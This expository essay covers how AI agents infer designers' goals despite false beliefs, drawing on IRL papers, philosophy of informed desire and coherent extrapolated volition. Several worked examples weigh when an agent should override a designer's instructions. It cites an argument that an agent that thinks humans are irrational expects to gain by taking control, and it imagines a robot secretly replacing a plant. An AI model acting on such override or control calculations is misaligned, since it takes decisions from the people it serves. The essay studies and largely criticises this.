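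If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but only if the observer knew what the program's variables stood for. The same problem arises with whatever plays the role of those variables in a human brain. With a real Alice, we would watch what she did when she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we would then be making many assumptions about people without noticing.

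### A vase behind an unlocked door

Suppose a robot starts in a hall and has to work in a study. It can get there in three moves, through a landing and a corridor, or in two moves through a narrow gallery, where it will knock over a vase. The designer gives the robot 1 point for each step it spends in the study. They leave the vase out of the reward because they think the door from the hall to the gallery is locked. But a caretaker unlocked it last week and emailed everyone about it. The robot assumes the designer read the email, but the designer didn't.

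The robot uses Mechergui and Sreedharan's expectation alignment method. The method lists which rooms may be goals and which may be forbidden, based on the best routes in the designer's model. The lists depend on what the designer believes about the gallery door.

| Room | What the designer believes: door locked | What the robot assumes they believe: door open |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | Possible goal | Possible goal |
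| Landing | Possible goal | Possibly forbidden |
| Corridor | Possible goal | Possibly forbidden |
| Gallery | Possibly forbidden | Possible goal |
| Study | Possible goal | Possible goal |

With the right model of the designer, the robot would go through the corridor. If something blocked the way to the landing, it would ask about the gallery before going in. But a wrong assumption about one door leads the robot to put three of the five rooms on the wrong list. It no longer lists the gallery as possibly forbidden, and even counts it as a room the designer may want it to visit. The short route then fits all of the robot's lists, so the robot takes it without asking and breaks the vase.

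The robot would have done better to doubt that the designer had read the email. Suppose the longer route loses 1 point, and a broken vase loses 50 points if the designer minds. A designer who knew the door was open and still omitted the vase presumably doesn't mind, but half of the designers who thought it was locked would mind. If the robot gives probability L to the designer thinking the door is locked, going through the gallery loses 25L points on average. The longer route is therefore better if L is above 4%.

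The robot could also consider both models and treat a room as possibly forbidden if either model marks it that way. The landing, the corridor and the gallery would then all be possibly forbidden. Every route to the study goes through at least one of them, so the robot would have to ask. This would save the vase, but a robot that did the same for every door and email would ask a lot of questions.

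### Correcting a designer who was right

An agent can also see a mistake where there isn't one. In the harmless version of the two-switch example, the designer rewards the left switch, which opens the study. Before the agent sees the reward, the designer is equally likely to want the study or the kitchen, so the probability q that the designer has the wiring backwards is also the probability that they want the kitchen. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for opening the right room and nothing for the wrong one, and loses 1 point for asking "Study or kitchen?"

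| What the agent does | Expected score | q = 0.02 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys and presses left | 10 − 10q | 9.8 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Asks, then opens the right room | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Acts on the supposed mistake and presses right | 10q | 0.2 | 3 | 9.5 |

Obeying is best when q is below 0.1, asking is best between 0.1 and 0.9, and overriding the designer is best above 0.9.

Suppose the agent sees the designer consult an out-of-date wiring diagram, sets q to 0.95 and presses right. But most people notice the date on the diagram and allow for it, so only 2% of those who consult it get the wiring wrong. The agent expects to score 9.5 but averages 0.2, when it could have averaged 9.8 by following its instructions.

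Asking protects the agent from a bad estimate of q. It scores at most 1 point less than the best alternative, whatever the real value of q, while pressing the wrong switch can lose 10 points. Even if the agent estimates q at 0.95, it expects overriding to score only half a point more than asking. If it thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that the real value is 0.02, it should ask.

The agent's expectations about what people want also matter. If nine designers in ten want the kitchen, the agent should override whenever q is above 0.5. This rule gives the best average score, but the designers it wrongly overrides all wanted the less popular room and knew how to open it.

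Armstrong and Mindermann describe a related danger, which they call the darker side of Milli and colleagues' case against blind obedience. If an agent wants to serve a person's goals but thinks the person is not fully rational, it will calculate that the person's choices fall short of the best ones and expect to gain by taking control. At the switches, the expected gain from overriding rather than obeying is 20q − 10 points, which rises with q. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formal model leaves out the value of letting people decide for themselves.

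### Options the designer never considered

In the gallery, the robot assumed the designer had considered and accepted the short route. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies errors of this kind. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts with flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper bag with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

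The robot uses the familiar exponential formula, which compares what a person chose with everything else they could have chosen. If the flashy bag was the only option, the formula gives the purchase a probability of 1 under every reward, so the purchase is no evidence of what the shopper likes. The purchase becomes evidence only when the robot adds the cheaper bag to the options.

Freedman and her co-authors tested five types of error in simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route they could think of, and the robot interpreted the demonstration using the wrong set of routes. Regret here is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the right set, so a negative figure means the error helped.

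| The robot's set of routes | Did the person consider the best route? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some that the person considered | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds some that the person never considered | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds some that the person never considered | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every type, so the error often made no difference to the robot's performance. The averages in the top two rows cancel out exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove that this must happen under certain conditions. Suppose the person would demonstrate the same route from either of two sets. The robot then gains as much by mistaking the second set for the first as it loses by making the opposite mistake, so the average regret is zero if both errors are equally likely. This cancellation does not help a robot that always makes the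 same error, such as assuming that everyone reads their email.

Errors of the type in the bottom row can lead the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants. In one example, the person considers two poor routes and demonstrates the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contains that route and others that are shorter and cross less lava. Because the person seems to have chosen the worst route available, the robot concludes that they prefer long routes through lava. The average of 2.059 is less informative than this example, because one of the 24 cases accounts for about half of it.

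Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot assume a large set of options, so that the person's choice is less likely to look like the worst one. This guards against a complete reversal but not against the errors with the peanuts and the vase, where the robot had added an option the person never considered.

### Small errors and large ones

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that the agent needs exactly the right dynamics to be sure of inferring a reward with the same best policies as the true reward. They presumed that nearly right dynamics would give nearly right results, but later showed that a slightly wrong model of the dynamics can lead to a very wrong reward.

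Skalse and Abate later found the same sensitivity to the discount factor, which researchers often choose arbitrarily. The sensitivity comes from shaping bonuses of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which don't change the behaviour of a person whose discount factor is γ. Suppose γ is 0.99 and Φ is a million for one particular room. An agent can't tell from the person's behaviour whether their reward includes this bonus. But if the agent assumes a discount factor of 0.98, the bonus no longer cancels out, and 10,000 points are left over each time someone enters the room.

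Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as serious. Skalse and Abate prove that two nearly opposite rewards can lead to nearly the same behaviour under the standard models in which people choose somewhat randomly. For example, if one person slightly prefers the study and another slightly prefers the kitchen, both will press the switches almost at random. An agent that confuses their preferences makes the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's scale, which ignores how strongly people care. In this example the error would do little harm, because neither person cares much.

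Other errors can be harmless. An agent that misjudges β, the parameter for how reliably people choose the best action, can still rank every policy correctly. Doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling all the rewards, so the agent is wrong only about the size of the rewards. This assumes the agent knows the person's whole policy. An agent that has only one written reward and a prior can still go wrong by misjudging β, as happened with inverse reward design in the case of the dangerous panel.

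The common exponential model of choice also tolerates many other kinds of noise. Skalse and Abate prove in an earlier paper that it leads to the correct optimal policies for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. But a designer who has the wiring backwards takes the worst action most often, so this tolerance for random mistakes does not extend to false beliefs.

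### Practice with known goals

Economists also try to infer what people want and believe from what they do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys economists' methods alongside those of machine learning. For a task with ten states and two actions, a person's policy consists of ten independent numbers, but Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns in the person's reward, beliefs and discount factor. Some of these unknowns therefore have to come from assumptions or other evidence.

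Economists often assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. True-world inference makes the same assumption. An agent that made it would always obey at the harmless switches, so it would never override a designer who was right. But it would also assume that the designer knew about the unlocked door, and the vase would break. Rawat and Rust point out that some methods assume rational expectations without stating it, because they learn rewards from records of what happened after each action and never model what the person expected to happen.

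Like the researchers who studied the Lunar Lander pilots, an agent that already knows the goal can use behaviour to learn about beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the direction of each serve is evidence of how the server thinks direction affects the chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players' choices are suboptimal because their beliefs are distorted. Inferring beliefs this way requires some assumptions about their form, and Rawat and Rust note that there has been little work on telling false beliefs from poor planning.

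In the switch example, the agent would need only one practice reward for opening the kitchen to work out which room the designer really wants. If the designer rewards the left switch in practice, they have the wiring backwards, so their real reward means they want the kitchen. If they reward the right switch, they understand the wiring, and the same real reward means they want the study.

In the vase example, the practice task has to involve the gallery door. The robot could ask the designer for the quickest way from the hall to the gallery. A designer who thinks the door is locked will send the robot through the study. But a robot that is already sure the designer read the email has no reason to set this task.

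With enough practice tasks, an agent might learn people's typical mistakes without anyone having to list them. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried this by training a neural network to predict behaviour from rewards, using examples where both were known. To interpret new behaviour, they searched for the reward that would lead the network to predict it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), which describes this work, says that nobody has extended the method beyond tasks small enough to describe in a table of states.

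Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to infer reward directly from behaviour. They prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, the network is as accurate as any method could be on the same evidence. It came close to the highest possible score on the benchmark from the 2019 work. The method requires new behaviour to come from the same kinds of people, making the same kinds of mistakes, as the training data.

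Past records like these could have corrected the agent's estimate in the switches example. If they had shown that only 2% of designers who consulted the old diagram got the wiring wrong, the agent would have obeyed. But the agent could not have used them to tell which designers were in that 2%. In the vase example, the records would help only if they included designers who had missed similar emails.

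### Changing the environment

Observing a person in different environments can also narrow down what they want. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to determine the reward, up to a constant, if their dynamics differ sufficiently. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the agent choose the environments in which it observes an expert. Their agent learned an equally useful reward with as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed. But their expert behaves optimally in each environment, apart from some randomness, so in effect it knows how each one works.

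If the agent doesn't know what the designer believes, a new environment may not help. Suppose someone rewires the panel so that the left switch opens the kitchen and the right switch opens the study, and the designer now rewards the right switch. The designer may want the study, or may want the kitchen and read every wiring diagram the wrong way round. The agent could show the designer what each switch does before asking for another reward. That reward would reveal the goal, but the same method would also work with the old panel.

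Asking the designer about a new environment is more useful in the vase example. If the robot asks for a reward for the same flat with the corridor closed, a designer who thinks the gallery is locked will probably object that the robot cannot reach the study. The robot then learns what the designer believes about the door, even if it had not suspected a mistake.

### Asking about beliefs and relying on priors

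The agent can also ask what the designer believes. At the switches, it only needs to ask "Which switch opens the kitchen?", and it can reuse the answer the next time the designer writes a reward for the panel. In the flat, the robot could ask for a sketch with the locked doors marked, which is better than asking about one door because a sketch can reveal a mistake the robot hasn't thought of.

For Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, an answer is more behaviour, and someone with strange enough motives could say anything. The agent therefore has to assume that people usually say what they believe. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. But the assumption seems safe enough for simpler questions, such as whether a door is locked.

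Prior knowledge of what people want can make up for missing knowledge of what they believe. Skalse and Abate's earlier paper gives a simple example. Suppose the agent has a list of likely rewards with a 95% chance of containing the true one, and its errors about behaviour cannot make it confuse the rewards on the list. It will then infer a reward equivalent to the true one at least 95% of the time.

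An agent with a prior that people dislike breakages would save the vase, whatever the designer thought about the door. In the switches example, a strong prior for the kitchen could do harm, because it makes the agent more likely to override a designer who really wants the study.

### Choosing when several goals still fit

The agent may still be left with several possible goals. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest that it make the choice with the smallest worst-case loss across those goals. If that loss is too large, the agent should look for more evidence.

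The robot in the hall can follow this rule without finding out what the designer believes. It could lose a vase worth 50 points by going through the gallery, but would lose at most 1 point by taking the longer route. At the switches, the agent could lose 10 points by pressing either one, so it should ask, which loses only 1 point. But the rule ignores probabilities, so the agent would ask even if the chance of a mistake were one in a million. To avoid asking too often, it needs at least a rough estimate of how often people are wrong.

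## Goals that depend on the mistake

An agent can know exactly what a designer believes and still not know what to do. Suppose a designer asks an office robot to look after their desk plant while they are away, and gives the robot 1 point for every day the plant is healthy. The designer thinks the plant is alive, but it is plastic. The robot knows both of these facts.

At the two switches, the designer wanted to reach the safe state, and the robot could still get there by pressing the other switch. Nothing the robot does will make a plastic plant healthy. No policy is expectation-aligned, so a robot using Mechergui and Sreedharan's method would correctly report that it has no solution. It would still have to decide what to do for the month, and it could aim at any of three things:

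- The outcome the designer expected, which is this plant alive in a month's time. The robot cannot produce it.
- The goal behind that outcome. If the designer likes to have something living on the desk, the robot could buy a real plant.
- What the designer would want if someone told them the truth. After two happy years with a plastic plant, they may decide that it will do, and want nothing done.

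In the switch example, all three would have led the robot to the safe state. Here, a robot that sought the closest match to the expected outcome might replace the plastic plant with a living one of the same species without telling the designer. The designer would come home to a plant that dies if they forget to water it.

In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams (1981) describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and thinks the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. He wants to drink what is in the bottle only because of this mistake, and Williams argues that this desire gives him no reason to drink it. His desire for gin would outlast the mistake, and another bottle could satisfy it.

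The wish to keep this particular plant healthy depends on a mistake, like the wish to drink from this particular bottle. What the designer would still want without the mistake depends on why they wanted the plant healthy. A designer who wanted the desk to look nice already has what they wanted. One who enjoys watching things grow still wants a plant, but not this one. One who would hate to let a living thing die has no reason to worry about this plant.

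### Keeping out phlogiston

The designer and the robot at least agree on what a healthy plant is. But an eighteenth-century chemist might tell a robot to keep phlogiston out of the laboratory. Many chemists of the time thought that things burn by giving off phlogiston, and that a candle in a closed jar goes out when the air can hold no more of it. Phlogiston does not exist, and the candle goes out because it has used up too much of the oxygen.

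Taken literally, the instruction requires no action, because phlogiston doesn't exist and the laboratory will be free of it whatever the robot does. If the robot looks for the closest real equivalent instead, it finds several candidates. The air that chemists described as full of phlogiston was short of oxygen, so the robot could open the windows. But chemists also thought that charcoal and metals were rich in phlogiston, so it could throw out the fuel and most of the tools.

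A chemist who wanted the candles to burn and the assistants to breathe would still want the windows open after learning that phlogiston doesn't exist, because that goal doesn't depend on phlogiston. But if the chemist wanted to own a jar of pure phlogiston, nothing real could satisfy that goal. A jar of hydrogen, which some chemists did take for phlogiston, might please this chemist, but only until the chemist discovered the mistake.

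Several formal methods for modelling a designer's beliefs leave this case out because they give the designer and the agent the same set of states. Mechergui and Sreedharan's robot takes the states the designer expected and looks for them in the true model. The methods of Reddy and colleagues and of Gong and Zhang allow people to be wrong about which state follows an action, but not about which states exist. The plastic plant example just about fits if one of the states is "the plant is alive" and the robot cannot reach it, but the phlogiston example does not fit because the true model has no matching state.

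### What values are about

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes the general difficulty. It treats a person as an ideal planner with a causal model of the world. Most of the variables in the model are latent, meaning the person infers them rather than observing them directly. The designer, for instance, sees green leaves and infers that the plant is alive. People mostly care about latent variables, and about what those variables actually are rather than their own estimates of them. Someone who wants other people to be happy wants them to actually be happy, not just look happy.

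Often something in the world corresponds to the variable a person cares about. Trees, for example, form a pattern that even an alien with very different concepts could recognise, since examining one tree reveals something about others. But a person may care about ghosts and want them to really be happy. An agent trying to help this person will make bad predictions if it plans with the person's model, but if it plans with its own, the happiness of ghosts may not be defined.

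The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth poses the problem without solving it. The agent can't avoid the problem by relying on the person's estimates. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world lower for a genocide only if the pictures show it, so the AI may infer that the person prefers genocides to go unreported.

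### Translating a goal between models

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had already tried to build such a correspondence automatically. An ontology here is an agent's model of its environment. The agent has an ontological crisis when it adopts a better model in which its old goal may not be defined. For example, a programmer might define a goal in terms of the movement of atoms, and the agent might then switch to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. De Blanc writes about one agent that changes its mind, but the old model could equally be a designer's and the new one the agent's.

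The idea is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one and score them there. If U₀ scores the old states, and φ(t | s) is the probability that new state s corresponds to old state t, then the new score is:

U₁(s) = Σ_t φ(t | s) U₀(t)

To find φ, de Blanc also constructs a map ψ in the other direction and tries to make each model imitate the other. Start with a state in the new model, translate it into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back. This should come close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. The maps are chosen to minimise

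Σ_x D_KL(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D_KL(A₁ ‖ A₀φ)

plus the same two terms with the models exchanged. Tˣ gives the next state after action x, A gives the sensor readings in each state, and D_KL measures the mismatch, as it did for the Lunar Lander pilots.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five cells. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. This was the best match from ten runs of a simple search:

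| Cell in the five-cell corridor | Corresponding cell in the four-cell corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right-hand end keeps its full score and every other cell scores 0, as most people would expect. But if the goal had been to stand in cell 3 of the old corridor, the translation would give 1 point to cell 4 of the new corridor and about half a point to cell 3. That suits a designer who chose the old cell because it was next to the right-hand end, but a designer who chose it because it was two steps from the left-hand end would want cell 3 in the new corridor too. The two models don't contain the designer's reason, so comparing them can't recover it.

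De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. The method also can't show that a goal is about something that doesn't exist, because φ must translate every new state into old ones. If the old model contains only happy and unhappy ghosts, every real state will be translated into some mixture of the two. Similarly, a robot that matched the plastic plant to the designer's model by appearance alone would conclude that the plant was perfectly healthy.

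### What an informed person would want

Instead of translating the goal, the robot could ask what the designer would want if they knew the facts. Philosophers have debated a similar idea as an account of what is good for a person. In Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986), a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with full information and faultless reasoning about means and ends, would want Lonnie to want. The answer is probably clear fluids. Railton asks this rather than what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself because the two could be quite different. Lonnie-Plus has no use for more information, for example, but might well want Lonnie to have some.

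In the 1990s David Sobel and Connie Rosati attacked the idea of full information. To compare two lives properly, an adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate both, an adviser would need to change character so completely that no independent personality would be left to prefer one of them. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) also considers the approach unworkable. Gwern's forum post *Against utilitarianism* includes a reconstruction of the argument. An adviser who tries the lives in turn knows too much by the later ones to live them as the person would, and an adviser who forgets each life before the next may give contradictory verdicts. Gwern replies that this matters only if the adviser must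 never be wrong.

Rosati also argues that people may not care what their ideal adviser wants. As Norlin puts it, someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self is obsessed with it.

These are serious objections to full information, but the designer with the plastic plant is missing only one fact. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments don't rule out accounts limited to what a person is capable of knowing. Railton thinks we have fairly definite answers about how someone's desires would change after a limited change in their beliefs. It is much less clear that many such changes would produce the same desires regardless of their order, and Railton admits that this is "a big 'if'".

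David Enoch asked in 2005 why informed desires should count for more than actual ones, if things are good for a person because they desire them. It makes sense to change a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If it did, whatever the watch showed would be right. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends informed desires against this challenge, despite his earlier attack on full information. He replies that the information is meant to let people's desires respond to what an option is really like, just as cleaning the palate between flavours of ice cream lets a taster respond to each flavour. On this view, telling the designer about the plant lets them form a desire about the object actually on the desk, rather than replacing their desires with better ones. The argument about Railton's account continues, most recently in Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's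 Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025).

### Extrapolating further

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes informed wishes as a target for a very powerful AI. It starts with a case much like the switches. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is to have box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. The full proposal corrects for much more than missing facts. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agree.

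Yudkowsky grades such extrapolations by distance. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained. At a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument. At a long distance, they would find their own extrapolated wish incomprehensible. The diamond and the plastic plant are short-distance cases, and the phlogiston is probably a medium-distance one, since the chemist would have to learn a new chemistry. Yudkowsky wants distant extrapolations to serve more as warnings than as instructions. His later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends the proposal only to developers who are "extremely confident" that they can align an AI with complicated targets.

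### Letting the person decide

An agent that acts on the wishes it thinks people would have may ignore the ones they do have. *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1958) describes how rulers have justified coercion by appealing to people's "real" selves, who supposedly want what the rulers impose. Berlin accepts that overriding people for their own good may sometimes benefit them, but he calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what they would choose if they were different with what they actually choose. A robot that threw out the plastic plant might be doing the designer a favour, but it would be wrong to record this as carrying out the designer's wishes.

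Better information doesn't remove the danger. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines a fully informed self who converts to a religion, which the information permits but doesn't require. This self wants the original person to convert too, though converting would be unreasonable from that person's point of view. Shemmer argues that advice becomes an imposition if nobody could justify it even to someone the person has good reason to trust.

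In short-distance cases, the robot can simply tell the person about the mistake and let them choose. Opening the boxes so that Fred can look inside is one of the ways to help on Yudkowsky's list. Berlin quotes John Stuart Mill's view that people should be free to make errors "against advice and warning", and someone can do that only if they have had the advice. So respecting the designer's judgement does not require the robot to spend a month watering plastic plants. Once the designer knows about the mistake, as with the person who mixed up the coffee tins, the robot can ask what they want instead of guessing the reason for the request.

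If the designer still wants the plant watered, the robot should probably water it. Yudkowsky thinks that between people, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" settles the matter. He makes an exception for a genie whose owner insists on a fatal wish. He doesn't think the genie helps by warning the owner and then granting the wish.

Railton notes that giving someone information may disturb the desires it was meant to reveal. A designer told only that the plant is plastic might ask for a real one, but might keep the plastic one if also told that they have been happy with it for two years. The robot chooses which facts to mention, so it still has some influence over the answer.

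If the robot can't contact the designer, it can leave the plant alone and write a note, since nothing will be lost by waiting. Sometimes the explanation would take too long, as with the chemist, who might need months of experiments to give up phlogiston. In the meantime the robot can open the windows, which the chemist would approve of as a way to let the phlogiston out.
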